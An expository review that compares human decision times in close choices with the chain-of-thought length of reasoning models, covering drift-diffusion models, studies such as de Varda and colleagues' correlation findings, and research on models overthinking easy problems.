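People can take longer to choose from one pair of snacks than from another, even when the difference in value is the same. In *Value Certainty in Drift-Diffusion Models of Preferential Choice*, Lee and Usher (2021) combined four experiments with 32 to 51 participants each. Participants rated snacks, reported how sure they were of each rating and then chose between pairs. For a given value difference, they chose faster and more consistently when they were surer of the two ratings. They also did so when they were surer about the better snack than about the worse one.

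This is harder to explain than it seems. If uncertainty simply added noise, choices between uncertain options would be faster, because noise carries the total to a boundary sooner. If uncertainty made people more cautious, they would be slower but also more consistent. The data show choices that are slower and less consistent. Lee and Usher get both effects by dividing each value by the uncertainty about it, so that the drift rate becomes

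$$v = d\left(\frac{\mu_1}{\sigma_1} - \frac{\mu_2}{\sigma_2}\right)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the values, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the uncertainties about them, and $d$ is a scaling factor. The table applies this to two snacks worth 6 and 4, with $d = 0.5$ and with the boundary and the noise both at 1.

| Uncertainty about the better snack | Uncertainty about the worse snack | Drift rate | Probability of choosing the better snack | Mean time |
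|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

The value difference is 2 in every row, but the mean time is almost twice as long in the second row as in the third. If the person is instead unsure only about the better snack, the drift rate becomes −0.5 and they usually choose the snack they rated lower. In the formula, uncertainty therefore makes an option less attractive as well as slowing the comparison.

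Lee and Usher estimate that this version best describes about 52 per cent of people, compared with 26 per cent for the standard model. The evidence that certainty itself speeds up choices is weaker than these percentages suggest. People choose faster when both snacks are good, and ratings of value and certainty were correlated. The regressions adjusted for the difference in the snacks' values but not for their total value, so part of the apparent effect of certainty may come from how good the snacks were.

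### When advantages pull in different directions

In a model whose drift rate depends only on the value difference between the options, conflict does not affect decision time. Choosing between the two jobs takes as long in this model as choosing between the two apples if the difference in overall value is the same for both pairs.

Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend proposed in 1993, gives a reason why they might not. In Lee and Usher's description, attention moves between the attributes of the options. The total moves towards the dull job while a person thinks about pay and back while they think about the work itself, and these swings act as noise.

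More noise alone would make the conflicted choice quicker. With the drift rate and the boundary both at 1, doubling the noise shortens the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.24 units and lowers the share of choices for the better option from 88 to 62 per cent. But the theory assumes people respond to noise by widening the boundary. If the boundary doubles too, the mean decision time is 0.92 units and 73 per cent of choices are for the better option. The prediction that conflict slows people down therefore depends on their becoming more cautious.

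Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formal way to separate conflict from indifference. They study how people want automated systems to make moral decisions, such as who should receive a kidney. A person has several priorities, and the model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately. A low total means indifference. A high total with nearly equal evidence on the two sides means conflict. Some invented scores show the difference:

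| Choice | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two banknotes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two apples | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Two jobs | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

Flanigan and Si, in some of their simulations, set the threshold for the total at 0.25 and count a choice as conflicted if the difference is less than a quarter of the total. By these rules, the choice between jobs is conflicted and the choice between apples is indifferent, although the difference is the same in both. Their definition of conflict is narrower than the one above, since the indebted person's choice, with scores of perhaps 0.70 and 0.15, would count as decisive.

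The model doesn't predict how long a conflicted choice takes, or even how consistent it will be. Flanigan and Si simulate several ways people might respond when they are conflicted or indifferent but have to choose. Someone who effectively tosses a coin will be inconsistent, while someone who always follows their most important priority will give the same answer every time and could do so quickly.

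### Separating the cases in people's answers

When people must pick an option, any of the four cases could lead to an inconsistent choice. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes how this makes it hard for economists to tell from choices alone whether a person is indifferent or indecisive. One solution is to let people give answers other than picking a single option.

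Duffy and Smith had 113 people judge which of two lines was longer, and paid them more for choosing longer lines. In half the trials, people could also let the computer toss a coin. They took longer to choose the coin toss than to choose the wrong line, and longer to choose the wrong line than the right one. They were inconsistent about when to use the coin toss. Each person saw each pair five times with the coin toss available. In 518 of these sets of five, they chose it at least once, but they chose it all five times in only 3.

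These answers probably reflect ties that people had to discover, since nobody could know that two lines were almost equal without looking carefully. One line was always longer, and the participants knew it, so strictly speaking these were close choices rather than ties. Choosing the shorter line of the closest pair cost only 33 cents, which gave people little reason to keep looking.

Other experiments let people avoid choosing. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) found that a model of incomplete preferences fitted most of the people who sometimes deferred better than a model in which they could rank every option. In a separate experiment with lotteries, people could say that they were indifferent between two options or that they couldn't rank them, and they took longest over the pairs they couldn't rank. The drift-diffusion model doesn't predict this, because it has no drift rate for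 options without comparable values. Treating incomparability as zero drift would make the choice slow, but would also imply that slightly improving one option should make people start to favor it.

Conflict is visible in how people talk. Flanigan and Si coded interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging, correcting themselves or arguing back and forth. One said they "wouldn't sleep well" after deciding, which someone indifferent between the options would be unlikely to say. Most of the signs are less specific, though. Someone who hedges might be conflicted or just unsure of the facts.

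The distinction matters little for some purposes. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a program learned a person's priorities much faster when the person could report indecision, but asking whether the indecision was conflict or indifference made almost no further difference. The distinction matters more for interpreting deliberation time, because long deliberation is possible in all four cases and a quick choice in at least three. The table's entries for conflict and incomparability are more tentative than the others because no theory described here gives a firm prediction for them.

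| Case | Predicted duration | Choice consistency | Response to a small improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, without conflict (two apples) | Long in the drift-diffusion model, shorter if the chooser expects little to be at stake | Low, with a slight lean towards the better option | Shifts the choice gradually |
| Conflicted (two jobs) | Long if conflict makes the person more cautious, short if they follow one priority | Low if the evidence is balanced, high if one priority decides | Tips the choice if the overall values are close, otherwise has little effect |
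| Indifferent (two banknotes) | Longest if the person has to discover the tie, almost immediate if it is obvious | Random, unless a habit such as taking the nearer one decides | Settles the choice once the person notices it |
| Incomparable (two careers) | Probably long if the person keeps looking for a ranking, short if they give up and pick | Arbitrary, unless the person adopts a rule or sticks to an earlier choice | Leaves the choice unsettled |

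## Whether models reason longer on problems that take people longer

People take a long time to make close choices, but they also take a long time to do long sums, because those have more steps. Most researchers who compare the length of models' reasoning with human response times have used problems that, like sums, have a correct answer.

### Seven kinds of problem

De Varda and his colleagues at MIT published the best-known comparison in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025. It covers seven kinds of reasoning, up from four in the preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*.

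| Task | What people and models had to do | Questions | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric arithmetic | Work out a sum given in digits | 84 | 60 people across both kinds of arithmetic |
| Verbal arithmetic | Work out a sum given in words | 84 | As above |
| Syllogisms | Reason from premises such as "all A are B" | 32 | 24 people |
| Consistency | Judge whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
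| Relational reasoning | Link comparisons, such as A to B and B to C | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judge what caused what in a short story | 144 | 58 people |
| ARC puzzles | Work out how one coloured grid turns into another, then apply the rule to a new grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

The figures for the first six tasks come from *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which reused them. The figures for ARC come from *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026), which reanalyzes the same data by success and failure. Some of the human answers came from earlier experiments by other groups.

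For each question, de Varda and colleagues compared the average time people took with the number of tokens in a model's chain of thought. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that, within a task, the two correlated at 0.57 on average for DeepSeek-R1. When de Varda and colleagues averaged times and token counts over each of the seven tasks, the averages correlated at 0.97. The findings held when they repeated the analysis with five other open-weight reasoning models.

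A correlation of 0.57 means that human times and chain lengths share about a third of their variance. If both follow bell curves on the log scale, then for two questions picked at random from the same task, the one that takes people longer also gets the longer chain about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The correlation also varies widely between tasks. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* cites de Varda and colleagues' correlations of 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning. On the ARC puzzles, Wang finds correlations between 0.16 and 0.30 for five reasoning models. At a correlation of 0.27, when two questions are compared, the one that takes people longer gets the longer chain 59 per cent of the time. People gave more than 200 answers to each relational reasoning question, so noise in the human times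 can't explain the low correlation for that task.

### Why the correlation across tasks is higher

Difficulty varies much more between tasks than between questions within a task. MIT News reports that arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and models, and ARC the most demanding. Most people could predict that a grid puzzle takes longer than a sum. When the task averages are this far apart, small disagreements between people and models barely affect the correlation.

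Averaging also removes any disagreement about individual questions, so a high correlation across tasks doesn't show that a model reasons longer on the particular questions people find hard. Suppose the token counts were shuffled within each task, so that each sum got the chain length of another sum. The task averages would stay the same, so the correlation across tasks would still be 0.97, but the correlation within tasks would fall to about zero.

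The correlation of 0.97 also comes from only seven tasks. Treating them as a random sample of possible tasks gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to nearly 1. Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with two other models and without ARC, and got a correlation of about 0.89 across the remaining six tasks. The same calculation gives an interval from 0.28 to 0.99 for that result.

Tasks also differ in the size of the answer, which could explain part of the match between human times and chain-of-thought length. People solve ARC puzzles by editing a grid, and in Wang's analysis the slowest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 79 edits, so people's times include a lot of clicking. A model that drafts the grid in its chain of thought also writes more when the grid is bigger.

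### Choosing between two explanations

A model could write more about a hard syllogism without doing more work to solve it. A syllogism's form partly shows how hard it is, so the model might have learned which forms usually come with long solutions.

The abductive reasoning experiment used problems whose wording gives no clue to how hard they are. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation when the evidence is inconclusive. Each of 120 people read 40 pairs of sentences, taken from the beginning and end of short stories, and chose which of two events better explained what had happened in between. Seven reasoning models answered the full set of 160 problems. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The two choices are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. The correct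 answer is the phone.

Item length correlates with human response time at 0.67, so length alone could produce a correlation between response times and token counts. If length also correlated with token count at 0.5, times and tokens would correlate at about 0.33 (0.67 × 0.5) even if nothing else linked them. Removing the effect of length from both left correlations of 0.23 to 0.55, including 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. The highest, 0.55 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, corresponds to 30 per cent of the variance in human times. Because those times are noisy, this is about 35 per cent of the variance any model could explain.

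The length of a single chain of thought is also a noisy measurement. The first set of results came from models that always chose the most likely next token, which sometimes sends them into loops. When gpt-oss-20b instead chose its tokens partly at random, and the analysis averaged 25 attempts at each question, its correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to about 0.55. The same change raised Qwen3-32B's correlation from 0.23 to about 0.32. DeepSeek-R1's correlation, with 10 attempts, rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance. De Varda and colleagues' data have one attempt per question, so their correlations within tasks may be too low.

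The same items were also hard for both people and models. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, on the items it got wrong.

### Judging invented words

The correspondence largely disappeared in a study of invented words. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used two existing experiments, each with 50 questions and 60 Italian speakers. In Experiment 1, people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In Experiment 2, they saw an invented word, such as *troganerio*, and chose the closer of two real words, such as *plotone* (platoon) and *assessore* (councillor).

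DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini answered each question three times with plain instructions and three times with instructions to answer as a young native speaker of Italian. Two models, two experiments and two sets of instructions give eight correlations between average token count and human response time, ranging from −0.10 to 0.28. Only the highest, for o4-mini in Experiment 1, is statistically significant. Even if there were no real relationship, eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

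Fifty questions are too few to rule out a weak relationship. If the true correlation were 0.3, the test would fail to detect it about 44 per cent of the time. But it would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.57, the typical figure from de Varda and colleagues, so that figure does not hold for this task.

The models also differed from people in which words they chose. In Experiment 1, DeepSeek-R1's answers matched those of individual people 49 per cent of the time with plain instructions and 53 per cent with the others, which is no better than chance. With plain instructions, it gave the same answer all three times on only about half of the questions, compared with a quarter expected by chance. People also disagreed with one another, typically splitting about 71 to 29. But when Chen and colleagues divided the participants into random halves, the two halves split in similar ways on the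 same questions, so some questions really were harder for people than others.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may not pick up the letter patterns that make an invented word sound meaningful. GPT-4o, for example, splits *silargloipe* into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which is a meaningful part of an Italian word. The models' training data may also have contained too little Italian.

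### Where the correspondence holds

The table compares the results for individual questions. Each range covers several models or versions of the instructions.

| Task | Questions | Correlation with human response time |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the seven tasks | 20 to 400 per task | 0.57 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 0.43 |
| Relational reasoning | 84 | 0.27 |
| ARC puzzles | 400 | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| Abductive reasoning, with item length removed | 160 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
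| Invented words, Experiment 1 | 50 | −0.10 to 0.28 |
| Invented words, Experiment 2 | 50 | −0.05 to 0.16 |

The correspondence seems to depend more on whether the same things make a question hard for people and for models than on whether the problem has formal steps. It doesn't require formal steps, since the abductive items have none. A sum with more numbers takes more work for both. In the abductive experiment, people and models tended to fail on the same items, but with invented words they often didn't even choose the same answers. The ARC puzzles are in between. People can see the pattern in a grid, while a language model has to work it out from text, and Hu and colleagues left ARC out of their own study because it depends heavily on vision.

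This explanation is tentative because the tasks differ in many ways and one of them, relational reasoning, doesn't fit. That task requires people and models to link the same comparisons, yet its correlation is among the lowest.

The questions about invented words are also more like the choice between two snacks than a long sum, since they have no correct answer and are hardest when both options seem equally suitable. In Experiment 2, o4-mini wrote more on the questions that split people more evenly, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.29. DeepSeek-R1 showed no such relationship in either experiment. The good evidence that models reason longer when people do therefore comes mostly from problems that require more work, and we can infer little from it about close choices.

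### The dispute over what the correlation means

In 2026, three letters in the journal criticised de Varda and colleagues' conclusions, and the team replied to each. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange.

Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave in similar ways without working in similar ways, and compared people and models to birds and cars. A bird and a car both take longer to cover a longer distance, for example, but we can't infer from this how either one moves. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match between how long models reason and how long people take still needs explaining. They place it at the "rational" level, which concerns how much effort a problem requires, rather than the "algorithmic" level, which concerns the steps a system takes.

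This reply largely accepts Dujmović's point. De Varda and colleagues can still claim that similar causes lengthen human thinking and model reasoning, since that doesn't require a shared mechanism. But the objection counts against stronger descriptions, such as MIT News's statement that reasoning models have "a human-like approach to thinking".

Vankov and colleagues suspect that models just reproduce the solution lengths in their training data. They pointed out that models write long chains even for "2 + 2 = ?". They also changed the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, which is supposed to influence how long the model reasons, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. If long chains were needed to reach correct answers, one might expect more reasoning to improve accuracy.

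De Varda and colleagues replied that chain length is linked to accuracy and follows several known sources of difficulty in arithmetic. On this view, the chain for 2 + 2 is long because the model writes a minimum amount of text for any problem. This defends the correlation, since a harder sum can still get a longer chain, but it doesn't show that the minimum text is useful.

Vankov and colleagues' point about accuracy is weaker than it first appears, because more reasoning can't improve answers that are already correct. Wang excluded arithmetic from his analysis because all the reasoning models were at ceiling. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* reports a test with more room for improvement. Changing gpt-oss-20b from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 54 to 69 per cent on the third of the items people found hardest, but made no reliable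 difference on the easiest third. The result comes from only one model and 52 hard items, but it is what we would expect if longer reasoning helps when a problem requires it.

The third critic, Yueqing Hu, argued that chains of thought may be a performance that doesn't reflect the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of the chains could still track the effort of human thinking. Hu then led the studies of effort settings and imitation described below, and both partly supported the correspondence.

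### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Wang tested whether the effort setting affects how closely chain length matches human response time. They gave gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b six of the seven tasks, leaving out ARC, at low, medium and high effort. Chain length correlated with human response time in every case, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model. The average correlation was close to 0.51 at all three settings.

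However, the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. In arithmetic, chains were about as long at high effort as at low effort. The changes were larger in some other tasks, but still small compared with the differences between tasks. Nearly identical chain lengths will have nearly identical correlations with human times, so, as Hu and Wang note, a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change length.

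Even an effort setting that worked well might not have changed the correlation. If high effort doubled the length of every chain, it would add the same amount to the logarithm of every length, and the correlation would stay the same. The correlation would change only if the setting lengthened some chains by a larger factor than others.

The statistical evidence for "no change" is also weak. Hu and Wang's three Bayes factors comparing the settings were between 0.41 and 0.43, which means the data are about 2.4 times as likely if the setting doesn't affect the correlation as if it does. By convention, a ratio below 3 is inconclusive. Each comparison used only 12 pairs of correlations, from two models and six tasks.

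Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that models learn during training how much reasoning to give each problem. This would explain why the setting has so little effect on easy sums, which never come near the limit. But the conclusion is based on two models from the same company, and the experiment doesn't show what happens to the correspondence when the amount of reasoning actually changes.

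### Sums that differ in one respect

Hu and Wang's other analysis is a better test of the idea that models have simply learned how long to write. If a model had learned a single typical length for arithmetic, it would write about the same amount for every sum. They therefore compared sums along four lines:

- addition and subtraction
- sums without and with carrying, such as 43 + 25 and 47 + 25
- sums with two and with three numbers
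- one-digit and two-digit numbers

Each of the four comparisons applied to both models and to sums in digits and in words, making 16 at each of the three effort settings. The harder sums got longer chains on average in 47 of the 48 comparisons. This count somewhat overstates the evidence, because the effort setting hardly changed the chains, so the three sets of 16 are nearly repeats of one another.

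How many numbers a sum contained had the clearest effect on both people and models. However, a sum of three numbers is longer to write out than a sum of two, so a model that restates the question will use more tokens even if the sum is no harder for it. Comparing sums with and without carrying avoids this problem, because 47 + 25 requires carrying but is the same length as 43 + 25, which doesn't.

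People took reliably longer over sums with carrying when the numbers were written in digits, but not in words. The larger model likewise showed a significant effect of carrying only for digits, though this effect was not quite significant for the two models together. Hu and Wang argue that a general habit of writing a lot is unlikely to reproduce such a specific human pattern. But an effect can be significant in one format and not in the other without differing reliably between them, so the match is less specific than it looks.

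These results count against the simplest version of Vankov and colleagues' objection, in which each type of problem has its own standard length. They don't rule out a more detailed version, in which a model reproduces worked solutions from its training data. Those solutions probably include an extra step when a sum involves carrying, so the model would write more on those sums. To separate this explanation from an effect of difficulty, researchers would need problems whose difficulty doesn't match the length of their usual solutions. The abductive items come closest, because their wording doesn't indicate how hard they are.

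### Models that learn by imitation

If models only imitate the length of worked solutions, training a model directly on long chains of thought should produce the same correspondence with human times. Hu and colleagues tested six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained in this way to reproduce text written by DeepSeek-R1, a procedure called distillation. They compared these distilled models with R1, ordinary chat versions of the same six models, and DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek built R1.

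| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 96% |
| Six ordinary chat models | 0.53 | 86% |
| Six distilled models | 0.34 | 90% |

R1's correlation is higher in Hu and colleagues' study than the 0.57 in the original study, probably because they left out ARC. If six tasks average 0.64, a seventh at 0.15 would bring the average down to 0.57, and the correlations on ARC are about that low.

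The distilled models were more accurate than the chat models, but their chain lengths matched human times less well. They seem to have learned to write long chains, but not when to write them. They wrote about as much as R1 overall, but their chain lengths across questions correlated with R1's at only 0.32. The correlation was 0.39 for the chat models, which had not learned from R1's text, though the difference could be due to chance.

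Hu and colleagues argue that this happens because reinforcement learning makes long chains more common only if they tend to lead to correct answers, while imitation teaches the student to reproduce every token, whether or not it helped. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of training overlap, because R1's own training also included many written examples to imitate.

They also claim that the distilled models multiply the length of an ordinary model's answer by about 2.44, whatever the problem. This can't explain the fall in the correlation, because multiplying every length by the same number would leave the correlation on the log scale unchanged at 0.53, as with the effort setting. The multiplier comes from overall token counts divided by accuracy, so it can be right for the models on average even if the ratio varies widely between questions.

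Some of the fall may come from how Hu and colleagues measured length. They ran every model once per question, always choosing the most likely next token. In the abductive experiment, gpt-oss-20b's correlation was clearly higher with an average over many attempts. If distilled models are especially likely to get stuck in loops, a single attempt would hide more of their real pattern. Hu and colleagues also counted only the chain of thought for R1 and the distilled models, but the whole response for the chat models.

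The ordinary models' results also make the correspondence look less distinctive of reasoning models. V3 and the chat models had no comparable training in long reasoning, but when they worked step by step, the length of their responses matched human times almost as well as R1's did. On the abductive items, V3's correlation of 0.20 was not reliably lower than R1's 0.33. Much of the correspondence may therefore arise simply because a model that writes out its steps writes more when a problem has more steps. On the ARC puzzles, however, the length of V3's responses had essentially no correlation with human times (−0.05), while the reasoning models had at least a weak one.

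## Long reasoning on easy problems and on failed attempts

Models tend to write more on harder problems, but they can do that and still write far more than an easy problem needs. Researchers call this overthinking, which *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines as spending tokens on thoughts that bring little or no gain in performance. The word covers three patterns:

- a high floor, where even a trivial question gets hundreds of tokens
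- re-checking, where a model reaches the correct answer and keeps testing it
- long failures, where attempts that end in a wrong answer are longer than attempts that succeed

Long reasoning that ends in a wrong answer isn't always overthinking, because it may have been a sensible attempt at a problem that turned out to be too hard.

### Thirteen solutions for 2 + 3

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models what 2 plus 3 is. The reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens on average as ordinary chat models. In one response, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, reached the answer in 39 tokens and then wrote another 862. The response contained 13 solutions, including ones that counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction and converted the numbers into Roman numerals.

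To measure how much of a response was useful, Chen and colleagues counted the tokens up to the first correct answer, $\hat T_i$, and divided them by the total, $T_i$. A model's efficiency is the average over $N$ problems:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i\,\frac{\hat T_i}{T_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The response to 2 + 3 has an efficiency of 39/901, or 4.3 per cent. The table gives the results for three sets of maths problems, with Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model, for comparison.

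| Problems | Llama tokens | QwQ tokens | DeepSeek-R1 tokens | QwQ efficiency | DeepSeek-R1 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV (elementary school) | 166 | 742 | 845 | 42% | 46% |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 220 | 773 | 1,056 | 51% | 49% |
| MATH500 (competitions) | 553 | 2,408 | 2,704 | 52% | 51% |

When a response contained the correct answer, the first solution had it more than 92 per cent of the time. The second solution often repeated the first one's method. On the elementary problems, the extra text improved accuracy very little, since DeepSeek-R1 was right 97.1 per cent of the time and Llama 95.6 per cent. The gap was much larger on the competition problems, where DeepSeek-R1 was right 96.4 per cent of the time and Llama 75.4 per cent.

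The measure is harsh because a model has no guarantee that its first answer is correct. Checking the answer might catch a mistake on some problems, even if it changes nothing on others.

QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 both re-checked more on easier problems. QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions on the two easiest of MATH500's five levels and 3.0 on the two hardest, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 and 3.9. Total length still rose with difficulty, because each solution to a hard problem was longer.

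Most of the excess length was proportional, since DeepSeek-R1 wrote about five times as much as Llama on all three problem sets. Both models' responses therefore grew by about the same factor, a little over three, from the elementary problems to the competition ones. A minimum response length is visible only on a question as trivial as 2 + 3, where QwQ used 901 tokens, more than its average of 742 for an elementary word problem.

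### Newer models on easy questions

Models that write no chain of thought correctly answer 81 to 97 per cent of the simple questions in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025). Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off, scores 96.3 per cent with it off, so reasoning could add at most 3.7 percentage points.

In *When to Think and When to Look*, Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) tested image-and-text models with and without reasoning, giving each model ten attempts at every question. Reasoning roughly doubled the median length of the smaller models' responses to easy questions but improved accuracy only modestly. It lengthened responses by a larger factor on easy questions than on hard ones, whereas DeepSeek-R1's responses were five times as long as Llama's regardless of difficulty. On one question, the largest model failed all ten attempts with reasoning, while the version without reasoning gave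 the correct answer in a single token. Models released after 2025 may use fewer unnecessary tokens.

### How a floor flattens the slope

It matters whether a model's unnecessary reasoning is proportional to what a question needs or a fixed amount. Suppose, hypothetically, that three questions need 20, 100 and 500 tokens of useful reasoning. One model writes five times as many tokens as each question needs, and another adds 400 unnecessary tokens to every chain.

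| Question | Useful tokens | Five times as many | 400 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 100 | 420 |
| Medium | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Hard | 500 | 2,500 | 900 |

The order of the questions is the same in every column. Useful reasoning grows 25-fold from the easy question to the hard one, and so does the chain of the model that writes five times too much. The chain with 400 extra tokens grows only 2.1-fold. On the log scale, these extra tokens reduce the slope from 1 to 0.24 but don't reverse it. The time people spend reading and moving flattens human response times in the same way.

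When the slope is flat, the length of a single chain is weak evidence of a question's difficulty. Suppose chain length varies randomly between attempts at the same question, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the natural-log scale, or roughly 30 per cent. A single attempt at the medium question would almost always be longer than a single attempt at the easy one without the floor, but only 66 per cent of the time with it. Averaging many attempts would recover the correct order of the two questions.

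### Ten models on repeated and compound problems

The main results in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) show nearly the opposite of a reversed slope. The headline of The Decoder's article about the paper, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, suggests that the slope does reverse.

The headline comes from a single example. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens on a squaring question than on one that asked it to add and then square, and its accuracy on the squaring question was 12.5 per cent lower. Zhang and colleagues ran each question eight times in their main experiments. If they did the same here, the drop in accuracy is one extra wrong answer.

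For one of the main tests, they wrote 40 questions in maths, science, language and code, each with 30 versions that repeat the same operation one to thirty times. One question, for example, asks for the result of updating a small grid of numbers $N$ times. They tested ten models with between 1.5 and 80 billion parameters. For nine of them, the rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the average chain length was at least 0.967. The exception was the smallest distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation was 0.875 overall and −0.35 on the language questions.

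These correlations are impressive, but they don't show that the slope is steep. A rank correlation depends only on order, so the invented model with 400 extra tokens would score a perfect 1. Averaging over 40 questions also removes most of the chance variation that can put individual chains out of order.

The other test asked whether lengths add up. Zhang and colleagues took 250 pairs of MATH500 problems from different areas, such as algebra and geometry, and gave the models each problem alone and then both together. If length measures work, the joint chain should be about as long as the two separate chains combined. They measured the deviation as

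$$\frac{\sum |C_{12} - (C_1 + C_2)|}{\sum (C_1 + C_2)}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the average lengths for the separate problems and $C_{12}$ is the average length for the pair. The deviation was between 0.32 and 0.53, so the joint chains missed the expected length by a third to a half. Two models with special training to control their length were still off by about a third.

A floor would cause this kind of deviation, because it adds tokens to each of the two separate chains but only once to the joint chain. If each problem needs 500 useful tokens and the floor is 400, the separate chains total 1,800 tokens and the joint chain has 1,400, a deviation of 22 per cent. But chains for MATH500 problems often run to thousands of tokens, so a floor of a few hundred can't explain most of the deviation Zhang and colleagues found. Their measure also counts deviations in both directions, so chance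 variation increases it.

Training can change these patterns. Zhang and colleagues trained the smallest model on correct chains selected so that their lengths added up. Its deviation fell from 0.53 to 0.31, and the correlation between length and repetitions on the code questions rose from 0.15 to 0.91. Its average accuracy on six other tests rose from 47.6 to 52.4 per cent, compared with 49.3 per cent after training on randomly selected correct chains.

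### A model trained on mazes

A model might match length to difficulty only on the kinds of problems it has trained on. To test this, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly what it had seen. They proceeded as follows:

1. They generated 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, all with the same method, called Wilson's algorithm.
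2. They solved each maze with A*, a standard search procedure that explores the most promising squares first, and recorded every step of the search.
3. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters to write out this record, as its chain of thought, and then the route.
4. They tested the model on new mazes from Wilson's algorithm and from other methods.

The number of steps A* takes to solve a maze gives an exact measure of the maze's difficulty. On 1,000 new Wilson mazes, the model found a valid route 80 per cent of the time, and its chains tended to be longer when A* needed more steps. This relationship disappeared on mazes generated by a less similar method. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a related paper on the same experiments, reports a correlation of 0.02 for those mazes.

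The model did worst on grids with no walls. It found a valid route on 5 of 100, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data rather than how much computation it requires. Their experiment does show that imitation alone can link length to difficulty, and that this link can break on unfamiliar problems. This result fits Vankov and colleagues' suspicion that models reproduce the solution lengths in their training data.

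It is less clear how far the result applies to a model like DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from whether its answers were correct. The maze model could hardly solve the empty grids, and the length of its failed attempts is weak evidence of how a competent model would divide its effort. Zhang and colleagues' repeated problems are also some evidence against the general conclusion. Few models can have trained on the same grid of numbers updated 27 times, yet the chains kept getting longer as updates were added. But a model has to work through the updates one by one, so more updates almost guarantee more text.

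### Shorter attempts at the same question

Early reasoning models often wrote more when they were wrong. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that, on hard maths problems, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens in incorrect responses than in correct ones. They also switched approach more often, using words such as "alternatively". But hard problems cause both long chains and errors, so differences between problems could explain the whole pattern.

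Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it*, ruled out this explanation by comparing attempts at the same question. They ran four reasoning models 20 times on each of 90 competition maths problems and 198 science questions. The table shows how often the shortest attempt at each maths problem was correct, compared with a random attempt and the longest attempt.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
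|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest attempts did much worse than the others for every model. The shortest attempts' advantage over random ones was smaller and less consistent. In one of the three competitions, for example, QwQ's shortest attempts were right 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.3 per cent for random ones. Endless loops can't explain these results, because Hassid and colleagues left out attempts that hit the token limit.

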